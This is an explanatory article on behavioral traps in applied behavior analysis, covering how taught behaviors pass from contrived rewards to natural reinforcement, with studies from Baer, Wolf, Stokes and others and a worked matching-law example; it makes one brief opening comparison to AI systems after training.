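# Behavioral traps: handing trained behavior over to natural reinforcement, in people and in AI systems

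## What is a behavioral trap?

A behavioral trap is an everyday setting that maintains and builds on a newly taught behavior without further help from the teacher. One small behavior is enough for a person to enter it. The term comes from applied behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that uses principles of learning from the laboratory to change behavior that matters in people's lives. Donald Baer and Montrose Wolf, psychologists at the University of Kansas, presented the idea in a 1967 talk and published it in 1970 as a short chapter, "The entry into natural communities of reinforcement". In a typical case, a teacher praises a withdrawn preschool child for approaching other children. The other children answer and offer toys, and after some weeks the teacher can stop praising because the play continues without it. Developers of AI systems face a comparable handover when a system leaves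 training and its users' reactions begin to shape what it, or its successor, does next.

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. If a teacher praises a child for sitting still and the child sits still no more often than before, the praise was not reinforcement, whatever the teacher intended. Extinction is the decline of a behavior that no longer produces its reinforcer. A pigeon that has learned to peck a disk for grain will peck less and less once the grain stops. Maintenance, the purpose of a behavioral trap, is the continuation of a trained behavior after the training arrangements end.

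Extinction reduces a behavior without erasing it. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026) describes how problem behavior that therapists have reduced through extinction often comes back when the person moves from the clinic to the home, or when the caregivers change. In the rats, the behavior that returned kept some of its old spatial pattern. A child who leaves a training program has therefore learned both the new behavior and whatever it replaced, and the next setting can bring back either.

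### Contrived and natural reinforcers

Where a reinforcer comes from matters as much as whether it works. Charles Ferster, a former collaborator of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose laboratory research supplied much of this vocabulary, drew the contrast in his 1967 paper "Arbitrary and natural reinforcement". *Direct Versus Indirect Response-Reinforcer Relationships in Teaching Autistic Children* (Koegel and Williams, 1980) repeats the standard example from Ferster. Someone who puts on a coat in cold weather is reinforced by getting warm, without anyone having to reward them with a sweet. Ferster considered an arrangement natural if the behavior had the same consequences in the clinic as outside it.

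Arbitrary reinforcement differs from natural reinforcement in two further ways. First, it follows only a narrowly specified performance, whereas natural reinforcement follows any behavior that works. A coat, a blanket or a seat by the fire can all warm a person who is cold, but a therapist who rewards putting on a coat reinforces only that. Second, it depends much less on what the person already does. Natural reinforcers already maintain some part of a person's behavior, and new behavior can develop from that part. A therapist with a bag of sweets can reinforce an act unlike anything in the child's life. This makes training easier, but the act is hard to maintain afterwards because nothing else the child encounters will reinforce it.

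A contrived reinforcer is a consequence that a teacher or trainer arranges to change behavior, such as a token or programmed praise, while a natural reinforcer is one that the everyday setting supplies without the trainer, such as a playmate's reply. The term "contrived" is Skinner's, and it appears in the title of his 1982 paper "Contrived reinforcement". Skinner did not object to contrived reinforcers. Schools prepare students for circumstances they will meet only later, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Verbal Behavior*, so few natural reinforcers are available during the lesson and teachers have to make some up. But contrived reinforcers "must be abandoned before the preparation is complete", Skinner wrote in a passage that the Foundation reproduces from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*. He wanted teachers to withdraw them during training, while a teacher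 is still there to see what happens to the behavior.

The line between natural and contrived reinforcement is not sharp. Praise is contrived when a therapist delivers it on a schedule, but natural when a grandmother gives it because she is pleased, though the two may look and sound the same. The practical difference is whether the consequence will continue after the trainer leaves. Morris and Bridges (2024), in *On the Identification and Use of Social versus Nonsocial Reinforcers*, also draw the distinction in practical terms. They write that some contingencies (rules by which a consequence follows a behavior) are built into the physical or social environment, and that behavior analysts program artificial ones where those do not suffice. They add that the choice of artificial reinforcer affects how far the behavior change spreads and how long it lasts.

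Koegel and Williams tested a related idea, that children learn faster when the correct response is itself the way to the reward. They worked with three severely autistic children, aged four to six, whose clinicians had reported unusually slow learning. At first the therapist handed over a reward after each correct response, and the children typically got 40 percent or less correct on all six tasks, in one case through 425 trials. Then the experimenters changed the tasks so that the correct response led directly to the reward. A girl who had been earning bits of cracker for imitating a "wh" sound now made the sound into a pinwheel and watched it spin. For the instruction "touch the book", they put the cracker under the book's cover. On every task the child reached the criterion in fewer than 25 trials. Reinforcer quality does not explain the difference. In three further pairs of tasks, one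 of the children worked for identical food under both arrangements, and learned in 5, 18 and 20 trials when the response led directly to the food, but much more slowly or not at all when the therapist handed it over.

This is strong evidence, for three children, that a tight link between act and reward speeds learning. It is weaker evidence about natural reinforcers, because some of the direct rewards, such as crackers under a book's cover, were as contrived as tokens. The experiment also measured only how fast the children learned, not how long they kept the skill.

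### Gains that did not last

By the late 1960s behavior analysts had used contrived reinforcers, such as tokens, to teach mute children to speak and to get long-stay psychiatric patients to work on the ward. Under the principle of extinction, behavior maintained by these reinforcers should decline when they stop, and very often it did.

Behavior analysts' favorite experimental method, the reversal design, made this hard to overlook. To show that a reward was responsible for a change, researchers would give it, withdraw it and give it again, and check whether the behavior rose, fell and rose in step. A clean fall when the reward was withdrawn proved both that the treatment worked and that the improvement would not outlive it.

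Trevor Stokes, later one of the main writers on the subject, encountered the problem as a student in Perth in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), a short recollection, Stokes describes talking with a friend who was training in social work and had spent time with juvenile delinquents. Staff in a secure institution could readily change the young people's behavior, but after release the new skills often went unused, because the outside world offered plenty of reinforcers for deviant ways of living as well as for law-abiding ones. This is an anecdote without figures, but it includes something that a simple account of extinction leaves out, which is that the environment after release was reinforcing other behavior.

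In a 1968 article, Baer, Wolf and their colleague Todd Risley had already listed generality, meaning that a change lasts and spreads, among the seven dimensions that define good applied behavior analysis. Pamela Osnes and Tara Lieblein, writing in *The Behavior Analyst Today* (2003), quote the article's best-known advice, that generalization "should be programmed, rather than expected or lamented". This makes generalization the practitioner's responsibility but doesn't explain how to achieve it. The behavioral trap was one of the first methods proposed.

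### The mousetrap

Baer and Wolf explained the idea by starting with an actual mousetrap. A householder without one can wait at the mouse's hole, grab the mouse when it comes out and kill it by hand, but this takes great patience, quick fingers and a strong stomach. A householder with a trap only has to put cheese where the mouse will smell it. Once the mouse comes to sniff the cheese, the trap changes its behavior completely and permanently.

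The comparison illustrates what Baer and Wolf thought a teacher should look for, which is a very small behavior that the teacher can control and that sets off a mechanism producing a very large change the teacher could never manage directly. For people, the mechanism is a natural community of reinforcement, meaning the people and circumstances in a setting that routinely reinforce a given behavior. Children at play, for example, reinforce sharing, talking and taking turns. The small behavior is the entry response, which is taught so that the learner comes into contact with the community. A child who never goes near the sandbox gets none of the reinforcement available there. Once the child joins in, the other children reward better talk and better play as well as the approach, and so teach skills that no adult had planned a lesson for.

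Recent definitions keep these elements. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* (2025) credits Baer and Wolf and characterizes a behavior trap by powerful reinforcers, low barriers to entry, and interrelated contingencies that increase and maintain the behavior. Its everyday example is joining a church. Anyone can walk in, the company is rewarding (as is, in some religions, the promise of salvation), and members welcome newcomers and ask them to return. The behavior need not be good to fit the definition, as the paper's main subject, mass shooting, shows. Some behavior analysts also use "trap" more loosely, for any natural social reinforcement that supports a new behavior. The narrower sense is more useful because it includes easy entry and growth after entry, which ordinary reinforcement need not have.

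Unlike a mouse in a mousetrap, a child can leave a behavioral trap. Baer and Wolf wrote of the trap as something that nobody could resist once inside, but a child can wander away from the sandbox, and the other children can lose interest. It takes observation to find out whether a particular community keeps a particular learner involved.

### The Ingram study

Baer and Wolf describe a study by Ingram of a preschool child who seldom interacted with other children in any skilled way. The teachers could not reinforce interaction that was not occurring, so they first primed the other children, prompting them to approach and engage the child. The teachers then reinforced the child's part in the resulting interaction, and the rate of interaction went up.

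Then the teachers lost control of the behavior, in the technical sense that it no longer rose and fell as they supplied and withheld reinforcement. The child's interaction stayed high without it. By the standards of the reversal design this was an experimental failure, because the researchers could no longer show that their treatment was producing the effect. Baer and Wolf saw it as the result a teacher should hope for. They took it to mean that the other children's company had become the reinforcer and that the child was in the trap.

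That reading is plausible and fits the sequence of events well. But the study, which was the founding demonstration of the behavioral trap, followed a single child and showed only that the teachers' reinforcement was no longer necessary. That the other children had taken over is an inference. The toys and games that came with company might have been enough, the teachers might have gone on smiling at the child without recording it, or growing a few months older might have helped. To separate these possibilities, someone would have had to change how the other children responded and watch what the child then did, and nobody did so.

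### Choosing what to teach

Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin came to a similar conclusion. They ran a token economy on a psychiatric ward in Illinois, where patients earned tokens for work and self-care and exchanged them for goods and privileges. Their 1968 book, *The Token Economy*, includes a rule they called the relevance of behavior rule, which is to teach only behaviors that will continue to be reinforced after training. Before setting up any reward, staff must therefore consider who in the patient's later life will reinforce the behavior, and drop it from the plan if nobody will.

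The rule is hard to fault as a filter, and it is stricter than it looks, since much of what institutions like to teach, such as sitting quietly, gets little reinforcement elsewhere. But it has two gaps. First, it excludes behaviors that are worth having even though the learner's surroundings ignore them. Second, a behavior can pass the test and still fail, because the reinforcement available in a setting has no effect on a learner who never comes into contact with it. Baer and Wolf's entry response addresses the second gap. To build a trap, a teacher must check that the target behavior will be reinforced and also find a small behavior that brings the learner into contact with that reinforcement.

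### A transfer of control

Stokes went to Kansas to study with Baer, and in 1977 the two published "An implicit technology of generalization", a review that grouped the field's methods for making changes last and spread under nine headings. The first was "train and hope", which meant teaching the behavior, planning nothing further, and seeing whether it appeared elsewhere. Osnes and Lieblein note that almost half of the applied literature on generalization fell under that heading. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (2026), a review of research on social skills, still includes "train and hope" among the strategies it uses to classify studies.

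Another of the nine was to introduce the learner to natural maintaining contingencies. Stokes and Baer placed both the relevance rule and the Ingram study here, and judged this perhaps the most dependable route to generalization. When Stokes and Osnes revised the scheme in 1989, they put contact with natural consequences first in a list of twelve tactics. Recruitment, in which learners prompt others to notice and reinforce their good behavior, came second. There were few supporting cases in 1977, and the high ranking owed a good deal to the reasoning that if reinforcement maintains behavior, a setting that reliably supplies reinforcement should maintain it too.

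Stokes and Baer praised the method but doubted that it technically counted as generalization. They defined generalization as the occurrence of relevant behavior "under different, non-training conditions", without the trainer scheduling the same events there as in training. Suppose a boy learns at preschool to greet people and then greets his relatives at home. If nobody at home reacts and he goes on greeting them for weeks, the effect of the preschool training has spread to a place where nothing supports it. If his grandmother responds with delight every time, the home is reinforcing the greeting, and the preschool only got it started. In the second case, control of the behavior has transferred from one contingency to another. In practice, Stokes and Baer used the term loosely, applying it wherever the later arrangements were clearly less demanding than the original training.

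The two cases can look the same for a long time, but they respond differently when the surroundings change. Greeting that has merely spread from the preschool is maintained only by past training, and extinction should weaken it whether or not the grandmother is there. Greeting that she reinforces may continue for years, but if the family moves away and the new neighbors do not answer, it is as vulnerable to extinction as it was on the day the preschool teacher stopped giving praise.

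## Why do some behaviors keep going on natural reinforcement while others fade?

Whether a trained behavior continues after the teaching ends depends on how much reinforcement it gets in the everyday setting and how much the learner gets there for doing other things. A child who has learned to approach other children may be welcomed at the sandbox and still leave for the swings because they are more fun. It also depends on when teachers stop praising the behavior, so of two children who learn it in the same classroom, one may keep it and the other lose it.

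### How a trap takes hold

Baer and Wolf's own example was the preschool, where they expected reinforcement from other children to "shape and maintain an ever-increasing repertoire" of social skills. *Integrative Review of Developmental Behavior-Analytic Concepts* (Jiménez, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2022) quotes the passage and adds starting to walk as another example of an entry response.

The entry response has to be easy because at first it earns little natural reinforcement. A child who plays clumsily gives the other children few reasons to pay attention. If the entry response were hard, the child would need a large reward to make it, and only the teacher could offer one. The response also has to lead quickly to something this particular child wants. A child who walks up to a group and stands unnoticed for ten minutes has made the entry response but has not been reinforced for it.

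Once the child is in the game, every minute is practice at talking, trading toys and waiting for a turn. Playing better brings more reinforcement, since a playmate who can keep a game going gets more invitations than one who stands and stares. That reinforcement leads the child to play more, and the added practice brings still more reinforcement. Over time, the sources of reinforcement also become linked. Talking gets the child into games, and games lead to friendships, so a quarrel over one toy no longer ends all the reinforcement the child gets in the sandbox.

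Behavior analysts call an entry response that opens up this much a behavioral cusp. In 1997 Jesús Rosales-Ruiz and Baer defined a cusp as a behavior change that brings a person into contact with new environments, where further learning can happen. Jiménez and colleagues report that they counted an entry response as a cusp if the trap shapes behavior beyond entry and that further behavior matters to someone. "Cusp" describes the learner's part in this process, and "trap" describes the environment's. A cusp can be common to nearly every infant, as walking is, or specific to one child, as a liking for baseball cards may be.

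The example of that boy comes from a 1996 article by Sheila Alber and William Heward, which offers teachers 25 ready-made behavior traps. Fishley (2021) retells it in *Behavior Traps*. A fifth-grader was struggling with reading and math, and the teacher noticed him putting his baseball cards in alphabetical order. Soon he was calculating averages, writing letters to his favorite players and finding their hometowns on the map. Alber and Heward turned such cases into five steps. The teacher picks a skill that the student needs and can practice often, finds out what the student likes, and makes that available to the student, perhaps through a club or a classroom job. The teacher then keeps the trap working by starting small, varying it and pausing it now and then, and measures the skill often enough to notice if the trap is failing.

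This advice includes strong bait, an easy start and plenty of practice. It has no separate step for reinforcement that grows as the skill improves, but the example includes such growth, since a boy who can work out a batting average gets more from his cards than one who can only sort them. Alber and Heward's trap also needs more upkeep than Baer and Wolf's. A teacher has to vary it and take breaks from it, on the assumption that even good bait loses its appeal over time.

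Much worthwhile behavior never comes under natural reinforcement because other children give it so little encouragement. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* found that introducing learners to natural contingencies was the most common maintenance strategy in the studies it reviewed, but it also cites observations of preschool play in which most peer reactions to prosocial skills were neutral or negative. Some researchers therefore taught the peers to praise. This can work, but training both the learners and their peers takes extra time, and praise from a trained peer is only partly natural reinforcement.

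There is little direct evidence for the whole sequence. Jiménez and colleagues searched journals for work on behavioral traps and got 65 results, but only two articles met their criteria, which excluded book chapters such as Baer and Wolf's. They concluded that the concept of a behavioral trap rests mainly on guiding hypothesis and anecdote, whereas decades of research support behavioral cusps. The individual links in the sequence have better support, especially the one between reinforcement and how much a behavior occurs.

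### Herrnstein's relation

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described pigeons that could peck either of two keys, each delivering food at irregular intervals. The birds pecked each key roughly in proportion to the food it delivered, so a key that supplied two thirds of the food got about two thirds of the pecks. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists later experiments that found this pattern, called the matching law, in mice, rats, monkeys and people.

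Herrnstein extended the law to a single behavior in 1970. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, set out the reasoning. Suppose that everything an animal does in a session, measured or not, adds up to a fixed total. A pigeon with only one key still has a choice, between pecking it and doing anything else, and the other activities have reinforcers of their own. Applying the matching law to that choice gives

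B = r / (r + r_e)

Here B is the share of time the learner gives to the behavior, r is the rate at which the behavior is reinforced, and r_e is the rate of reinforcement for everything else, converted into the same units as r. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* explains r_e as the rate of reinforcement at which responding reaches half its maximum. If r_e is 10 an hour, a behavior that earns 10 reinforcers an hour takes up half the time. Further increases in B take more and more reinforcement. The behavior has to earn 30 reinforcers an hour to reach 75 percent and 90 to reach 90 percent.

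No rate of reinforcement is enough by itself to keep a behavior going, because the alternatives also matter. Praise that keeps a child reading in a bare room may not keep the same child reading in a room with a television.

Nevin and Grace judge the fit excellent under most conditions if food becomes available at irregular intervals, but they note that the equation fails at very high rates of reinforcement and in long sessions. Animals also tend to undermatch, meaning they favor the better option somewhat less than the law predicts. Researchers allow for this by raising the ratio of reinforcement rates to a power, which would be 1 for perfect matching. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives this power as about 0.8 in animal experiments.

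The relation is harder to apply to traps. On an irregular-interval schedule, a pigeon that slows down a little still collects nearly all the food, and experimenters like such schedules because they keep r steady. In a sandbox, r depends on what the child does, and a trap works because of that dependence. The relation can therefore describe a trap only with an added assumption about how natural reinforcement changes as the behavior grows.

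### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements of any child. Let B be the share of free time that a child spends playing with others. The reinforcement for playing has two parts, so that r = c + n(B), where c is the number of contrived reinforcers per hour from the teacher and n(B) the number of natural ones from the other children. Let

n(B) = 40B² / (B² + 0.6)

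and let r_e be 10. The squared term represents the benefit of practice. When the child goes from playing 10 percent of the time to 20 percent, natural reinforcement rises from 0.7 to 2.5 an hour, almost four times as much for twice the play. At higher levels the curve flattens, because the other children can respond only so often.

We also assume that the share of time the child spends on the behavior moves gradually toward the value Herrnstein's relation gives for the current rate of reinforcement. The table shows that value with and without five contrived reinforcers an hour.

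| Current share of time (B) | Natural reinforcers per hour | Share it moves toward, c = 0 | Share it moves toward, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 2% | 34% |
| 15% | 1.4 | 13% | 39% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 5.2 | 34% | 51% |
| 60% | 15.0 | 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 18.0 | 64% | 70% |

Without the teacher, the child's time stops shifting only where B equals n(B) / (n(B) + 10). One solution is B = 0, since a child who never plays gets nothing for playing. For any other solution, dividing both sides by B and rearranging gives 50B² − 40B + 6 = 0, which holds at B = 0.2 and B = 0.6. The 60 percent level is stable, because a child who plays slightly more or less drifts back to it. The 20 percent level is a tipping point, where a child just above it climbs to 60 percent and a child just below it stops playing.

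When the child spends 10 percent of the time playing with others, an hour of play yields about 6.6 reinforcers and an hour of anything else about 11.1, so the child moves away from the group. At 30 percent, play yields 17.4 and everything else 14.3, so the child moves toward the group. At 20 percent and again at 60 percent, the two yields are equal. Psychologists call this drift toward whatever currently yields more reinforcement melioration, and *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* lists it among the strategies that could lead animals to match. A meliorating child can get stuck at zero play, collecting 10 reinforcers an hour from everything else. The total would be 25 at 60 percent, but until play reaches 20 percent, an hour of it yields less than an hour of anything else.

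When the teacher adds five contrived reinforcers an hour, the low resting point disappears, and a child who starts at zero climbs past the tipping point and settles at about 70 percent. If the teacher stops then, play falls only to 60 percent and stays there. If the teacher stops while the child is still at 15 percent, natural reinforcement comes at 1.4 an hour, which supports only 13 percent. Play at 13 percent brings even less reinforcement, so the behavior keeps declining until it dies out.

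The tipping point depends on the assumption that a more skilled child gets more reinforcement from each minute of play. If every minute produced the same amount regardless of skill, for example n(B) = 25B, play would still settle at 60 percent, but there would be no tipping point and even the smallest amount of play would grow. A tipping point therefore seems more likely for conversation or cooperative play, where beginners do badly, than for eating an available snack. Undermatching with the exponent of 0.8 leaves the pattern the same, but the upper level becomes 57 percent and the tipping point about 10 percent.

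### When to stop, and what competes

In the example, the right time to withdraw contrived reinforcers depends on how far the behavior has grown, which a teacher can't tell directly from the number of lessons or the child's score in training. A child who has just reached 25 percent is past the tipping point, but a week at home with a cold could put the same child back below it, so a prudent teacher would wait for a wider margin. Nobody can directly observe a real child's tipping point, so teachers usually make contrived reinforcers gradually rarer and watch what happens.

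The rate of contrived reward mainly affects how long the change takes. In the example, any steady rate above about 0.46 an hour, or roughly one reinforcer every two hours, would eventually carry the child over the threshold, but a rate just above that would work very slowly. With play at 10 percent, the relation gives 10.4 percent for 0.5 reinforcers an hour and 36 percent for five an hour. Once the rewards stop, the child settles at the same 60 percent in either case.

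Competing reinforcement has a larger effect. Suppose someone puts a tablet computer in the play corner and r_e rises from 10 to 12. The stable level falls from 60 to 48 percent and the tipping point rises from 20 to 29 percent, so the trap is weaker and harder to enter. When r_e passes about 12.7, the two levels meet near 38 percent and vanish, and play then falls to zero however well established it was. Halving r_e from 10 to 5 raises the stable level to 81 percent and lowers the tipping point to 8 percent, so putting the tablet away may do more for a child's social play than another month of praise.

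Good results during training can hide the problem. With r_e at 13 and the teacher still supplying five reinforcers an hour, the child plays about 61 percent of the time. That is only nine points less than in the setting where the trap works, so the teacher would probably be satisfied with the record. When the teacher stops, the behavior falls to zero. The fall may be slow, because the downward pull is less than one percentage point when play is at around 38 percent, and someone doing a short follow-up could mistake the slow decline for maintenance. Stokes's friend in Perth had described something similar in young people after their release.

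Changing the setting back may not restore the behavior. Taking the tablet away after play has fallen to 15 percent returns r_e to 10, but play is now below the tipping point, so someone has to start the praise again. The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behavior, such as clowning that gets laughs from classmates.

### What a long history adds

Parents and teachers often expect a well-practiced behavior to continue on its own, and research on behavioral momentum partly supports them. Nevin and Grace compare ongoing behavior to a moving body, where the behavior's rate corresponds to speed and its resistance to disruption corresponds to mass. A rich history of reinforcement in a setting makes a behavior more resistant to disruption there, even if its rate doesn't reflect this. The added resistance may only become visible when something disrupts the behavior.

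An experiment John Nevin published in 1974 illustrates the idea. Hungry pigeons pecked a key for food while two signals alternated. The birds earned about 60 reinforcers an hour during one signal and about 20 during the other. Once pecking was steady, Nevin disrupted it by giving free food between the signals at various rates. Pecking fell during both signals, but always by a smaller proportion during the one that had brought more frequent food. Nevin also tested extinction and found that pecking lasted longer where food had been more frequent or more plentiful. The comparison is strong because each bird served as its own control and experienced the same disruption under both signals.

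Nevin and Grace argue that a behavior's resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much reinforcement goes with a situation, rather than on how tightly reinforcement follows each response. Podlesnik and DeLeon (2015) extended this theory to applied work, where it can help a teacher plan a handover. Praise for play at the sandbox should therefore make that play more durable, while hundreds of rewards in a therapy room would mostly make behavior more persistent there.

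The other implication is that a behavior with a richer history of reinforcement can survive a longer gap in reinforcement. Suppose that two children both play with others 60 percent of the time, and then all their playmates go away. With nobody to reinforce play, a child with a lean history loses half of the remaining behavior each week, and a child with a rich history loses a quarter (these rates too are invented). After two weeks the first child is at 15 percent and the second at 34 percent. If the playmates return then, with everything else as in the worked example, the second child climbs back to 60 percent and the first stops playing with others. If the playmates stay away for four weeks, the child with the rich history falls to 19 percent and also stops playing with others, even after they return.

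So earlier training can keep a behavior going through gaps in reinforcement, which is useful because holidays, illnesses and staff changes often interrupt real settings. It cannot make up for a setting where r_e is permanently too high. There, the behavior of the child with the rich history still falls to zero, but later than the other child's.

Behavior reinforced only some of the time often lasts longer after reinforcement stops than behavior reinforced every time. This partial reinforcement extinction effect seems to contradict the rule that richer histories of reinforcement make behavior more resistant. Nevin and Grace explain it by generalization decrement, the loss of responding when conditions no longer resemble those of training. When rewards end, conditions change drastically for a learner used to a reward every time, but a learner who has already gone long stretches without one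 may hardly notice. This gives teachers another reason to make rewards rarer before stopping them.

### What the model leaves out

Herrnstein's relation assumes the reinforcer is already known and does not help anyone find one. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991) make this objection to the matching law in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*. They point out that a toy that reinforces one child's behavior today may do nothing for another child, or for the same child tomorrow. In the worked example, n(B) is the same on Monday morning as on Friday afternoon, but on a real playground it would change.

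Their alternative also explains satiation, the loss of a reinforcer's power when a person has had enough of it. In their view, access to an activity works as reinforcement when the arrangement keeps a person below the amount they would freely choose. They cite an experiment by William Timberlake and a colleague in which rats could run in a wheel and eat. The experimenters could make food reinforce running or running reinforce food by changing only how much of one activity was required for a given amount of the other, with overall deprivation unchanged. On this account, company is a strong reinforcer for a child who gets less of it than they want and a weak one for a child who spends every afternoon with four cousins. A trap may also weaken as it succeeds, because the child now has enough company. Linked contingencies help because a child who has had enough of digging may still want to hear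 the end of a joke.

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan also warn that if a teacher withholds approval for a long time to make it more valuable, the child may seek approval from peers instead, and the teacher's approval then has less effect. This is a problem for a teacher who wants to keep control, but it could be the ideal result for one who wants to hand control over, depending on what the peers approve of.

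The worked example also leaves out unpleasant consequences. In it, other children can ignore the learner, which lowers n(B), but they cannot jeer. A single humiliation might end a behavior that was well above its tipping point. This is probably the most serious omission for social skills, because many peer reactions to prosocial behavior are negative.

Herrnstein's equation also leaves out instructions because, as Nevin and Grace note, it takes no account of the signals that precede a behavior. When a mother says "ask them if you can be the goalkeeper," her child may join the game with a level of skill that would have taken weeks of praise to build. Instructions can also keep someone going for a while without reinforcement, as when a patient continues dull exercises because a physiotherapist has said the knee will improve by spring.

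Podlesnik and DeLeon note that larger and more frequent reinforcers affect behavior more, and delayed ones affect it less. The worked example counts every reinforcer equally, whether it arrives at once or next month, so the model is too optimistic about skills such as reading. The natural reinforcer for reading is a good story, but a beginner who sounds out each word has forgotten how a sentence began by the time they reach its end. A teacher who stops giving stickers at that point removes them before the stories have begun to reinforce reading.

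## How are contrived rewards replaced by natural ones?

A practitioner plans the switch to natural rewards before giving the first contrived one, because the plan determines which behavior to teach. For example, a reading teacher who knows that stories must eventually replace stickers as the reward will choose short, funny stories for the first lessons.

### Watching the setting first

Stokes and Osnes grouped the tactics in their 1989 scheme under three principles. The first, to exploit current functional contingencies, means that a teacher should use the consequences that already affect behavior in the learner's surroundings before inventing new ones. Tactics under this principle include making contact with natural consequences, recruiting them, changing the consequences that support the wrong behavior, and reinforcing the new behavior when it appears somewhere new.

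Replacing contrived rewards with natural ones depends on knowing which behaviors people in the setting already respond to. A preschool teacher might spend several play periods recording which ways of approaching other children get a response, from whom and how soon. If a group shrugs when a child asks "can I play?" but immediately gives a job to a child who brings a spare bucket, bringing a bucket is the better behavior to teach.

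The teacher also has to find out what this particular learner will work for. In *Functional communication training using assistive devices*, Durand (1999) first assessed the function of problem behavior in five students with severe disabilities, meaning what each student got out of it. A student who screams may be getting attention, a snack or a break from a hard task. Durand then taught the students to use a communication device to ask for what the behavior had been getting them. This kind of assessment is more useful than a list of favorite toys because it identifies a reinforcer that the student's surroundings already supply.

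### Building a response that others will answer

The entry response has to get a reaction from people who are untrained and possibly impatient. A shop assistant won't respond to a gesture that only a child's mother understands, but might respond to a device that produces a clear request. If the learner never makes the response, the teacher has to start it, as teachers did with Polly, a preschooler who avoided the outdoor play equipment.

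*Establishing Use of Crutches by a Mentally Retarded Spina Bifida Child* (Horner, 1971) describes teaching a five-year-old boy to walk with crutches. He had an intellectual disability and spina bifida, a malformation of the spine that can weaken the legs. Horner first taught him to walk between parallel bars, in six steps that came progressively closer to the final movement, and then to walk with crutches, in ten steps. The trainer physically guided the boy's movements and gradually reduced the guidance, a technique called fading.

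During the work on the bars, Horner stopped the reinforcement for a time, and the boy stopped using them. A single reinforcer that he did not have to earn brought the behavior back completely, so he had not lost the skill. Walking between two bars got him nothing once the trainer's rewards ended, and more practice would not have changed that. Walking on crutches can bring natural rewards, because it can take a child to places such as lunch.

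How well a learner must perform a behavior depends on who will respond to it. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* (2015), a review of autism treatments, describes rewarding a child for trying, even if the result is poor. This keeps a beginner motivated, but other children are less generous than the trainer. The trainer therefore has to raise the standard to what other children will respond to before leaving the child with them.

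### Pairing, thinning and probing

Before withdrawing the contrived reinforcers, the teacher delivers them together with natural ones. For example, a child gets a token and a smile, or a sticker and a minute to enjoy the finished picture. A consequence that regularly accompanies an effective reinforcer can become reinforcing itself, which helps a learner who is indifferent to smiles. This effect may fade when the tokens stop, unless smiles also lead to something else the child wants, such as a turn in a game.

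Some teachers avoid most of the handover by using natural reinforcement from the first lesson. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* describes an approach in which a child who imitates an act of pretend play with a favorite toy gets to keep playing with it. This leaves the teacher with fewer contrived rewards to withdraw later, but it restricts the lesson to things the child already wants.

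Once the behavior is steady, the teacher starts thinning the rewards, giving one for every second or third instance, then for fewer, and waiting longer before giving it. A token that used to come right after each friendly remark might come at the end of play, and later at the end of the day. During the delay, the only immediate consequences come from the other children.

The figures below extend the worked example of a child learning to play with others to thinning. They assume that play is already well established and that the teacher waits for it to settle after each cut in rewards. Everything else the child could do yields 10 reinforcers an hour in the first setting and 13 in the second.

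| Contrived reinforcers per hour | Time spent playing, alternatives yield 10 | Time spent playing, alternatives yield 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 65% | 53% |
| 1 | 63% | 49% |
| 0 | 60% | 0% |

Thinning gives some warning, because play drops by 12 points in the bad setting and only 7 in the good one as reinforcers go from five an hour to one. But a teacher in the bad setting who has thinned to one reinforcer an hour still sees the child playing about half the time, and could easily conclude that the handover has nearly succeeded when the play still depends on that one reinforcer.

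For this reason teachers also run probes, in which they withhold all contrived reinforcers for a limited period and record what happens. A probe can come long before the teacher intends to stop the rewards for good, and a bad result does little harm if the rewards resume promptly. It has to last long enough to show a slow decline. It should also take place in the setting where the behavior has to continue, with the people who will be there, because a child may keep performing for a trainer who is nearby, even when the trainer has no rewards to give.

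### Teaching learners to ask for reinforcement

Good behavior is easy to overlook. A teacher with thirty pupils notices the one who is throwing pencils but may not respond at all to one who has quietly finished a worksheet. With recruitment, the pupil seeks the teacher's attention instead of waiting to be noticed.

Seymour and Stokes (1976), in *Self-Recording in Training Girls to Increase Work and Evoke Staff Praise*, worked with four adolescent girls in a maximum-security institution for offenders, chosen because a token program run by the staff had not worked for them. A therapist met the girls outside their vocational training sessions and taught them to record their own work in those sessions. A few days after a girl's work had increased, she also began recording her cues, which were comments that tended to draw praise from the staff. The therapist gave tokens for the recorded work and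 cues.

The researchers tested the procedure with a multiple-baseline design. They introduced the recording of work at different times in the two or three settings that each girl attended every day, and checked whether work rose in each setting only after recording began there. This design suits research on handovers because, unlike a reversal design, it does not require the improvement to disappear when the treatment stops.

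Three of the girls did more work and gave more cues, and the staff praised them more. The fourth girl's work did not improve, so the researchers ended her self-recording and never introduced the cues. This was sensible, because drawing attention to poor work is likely to bring criticism.

The study also included short follow-up periods in which the therapist stopped giving tokens for the girls' records. Both the girls' behavior and the staff's held up. This could mean that staff praise had taken over from the tokens, or only that the three girls' habits had not yet had time to fade. A follow-up of several months, with new staff, would have been a much better test.

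Two years later Stokes, Susan Fowler and Baer tried recruitment with much younger learners, in "Training preschool children to recruit natural communities of reinforcement". The eight children were four to six years old, and four were developing typically while four had marked difficulties. The researchers taught the children to judge the quality of their own work and then prompt a teacher to comment on it. They again used multiple baselines. The children also used the skill with teachers who had not trained them, and those teachers praised them more often.

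The children learn to judge their work before they learn to ask about it, because they need to know when to ask as well as how. A four-year-old who holds up every scribble and asks "Is this good?" will get a few kind words and then, fairly soon, be asked to sit down. If she can tell careful work from careless work, she will ask when an honest teacher can say yes.

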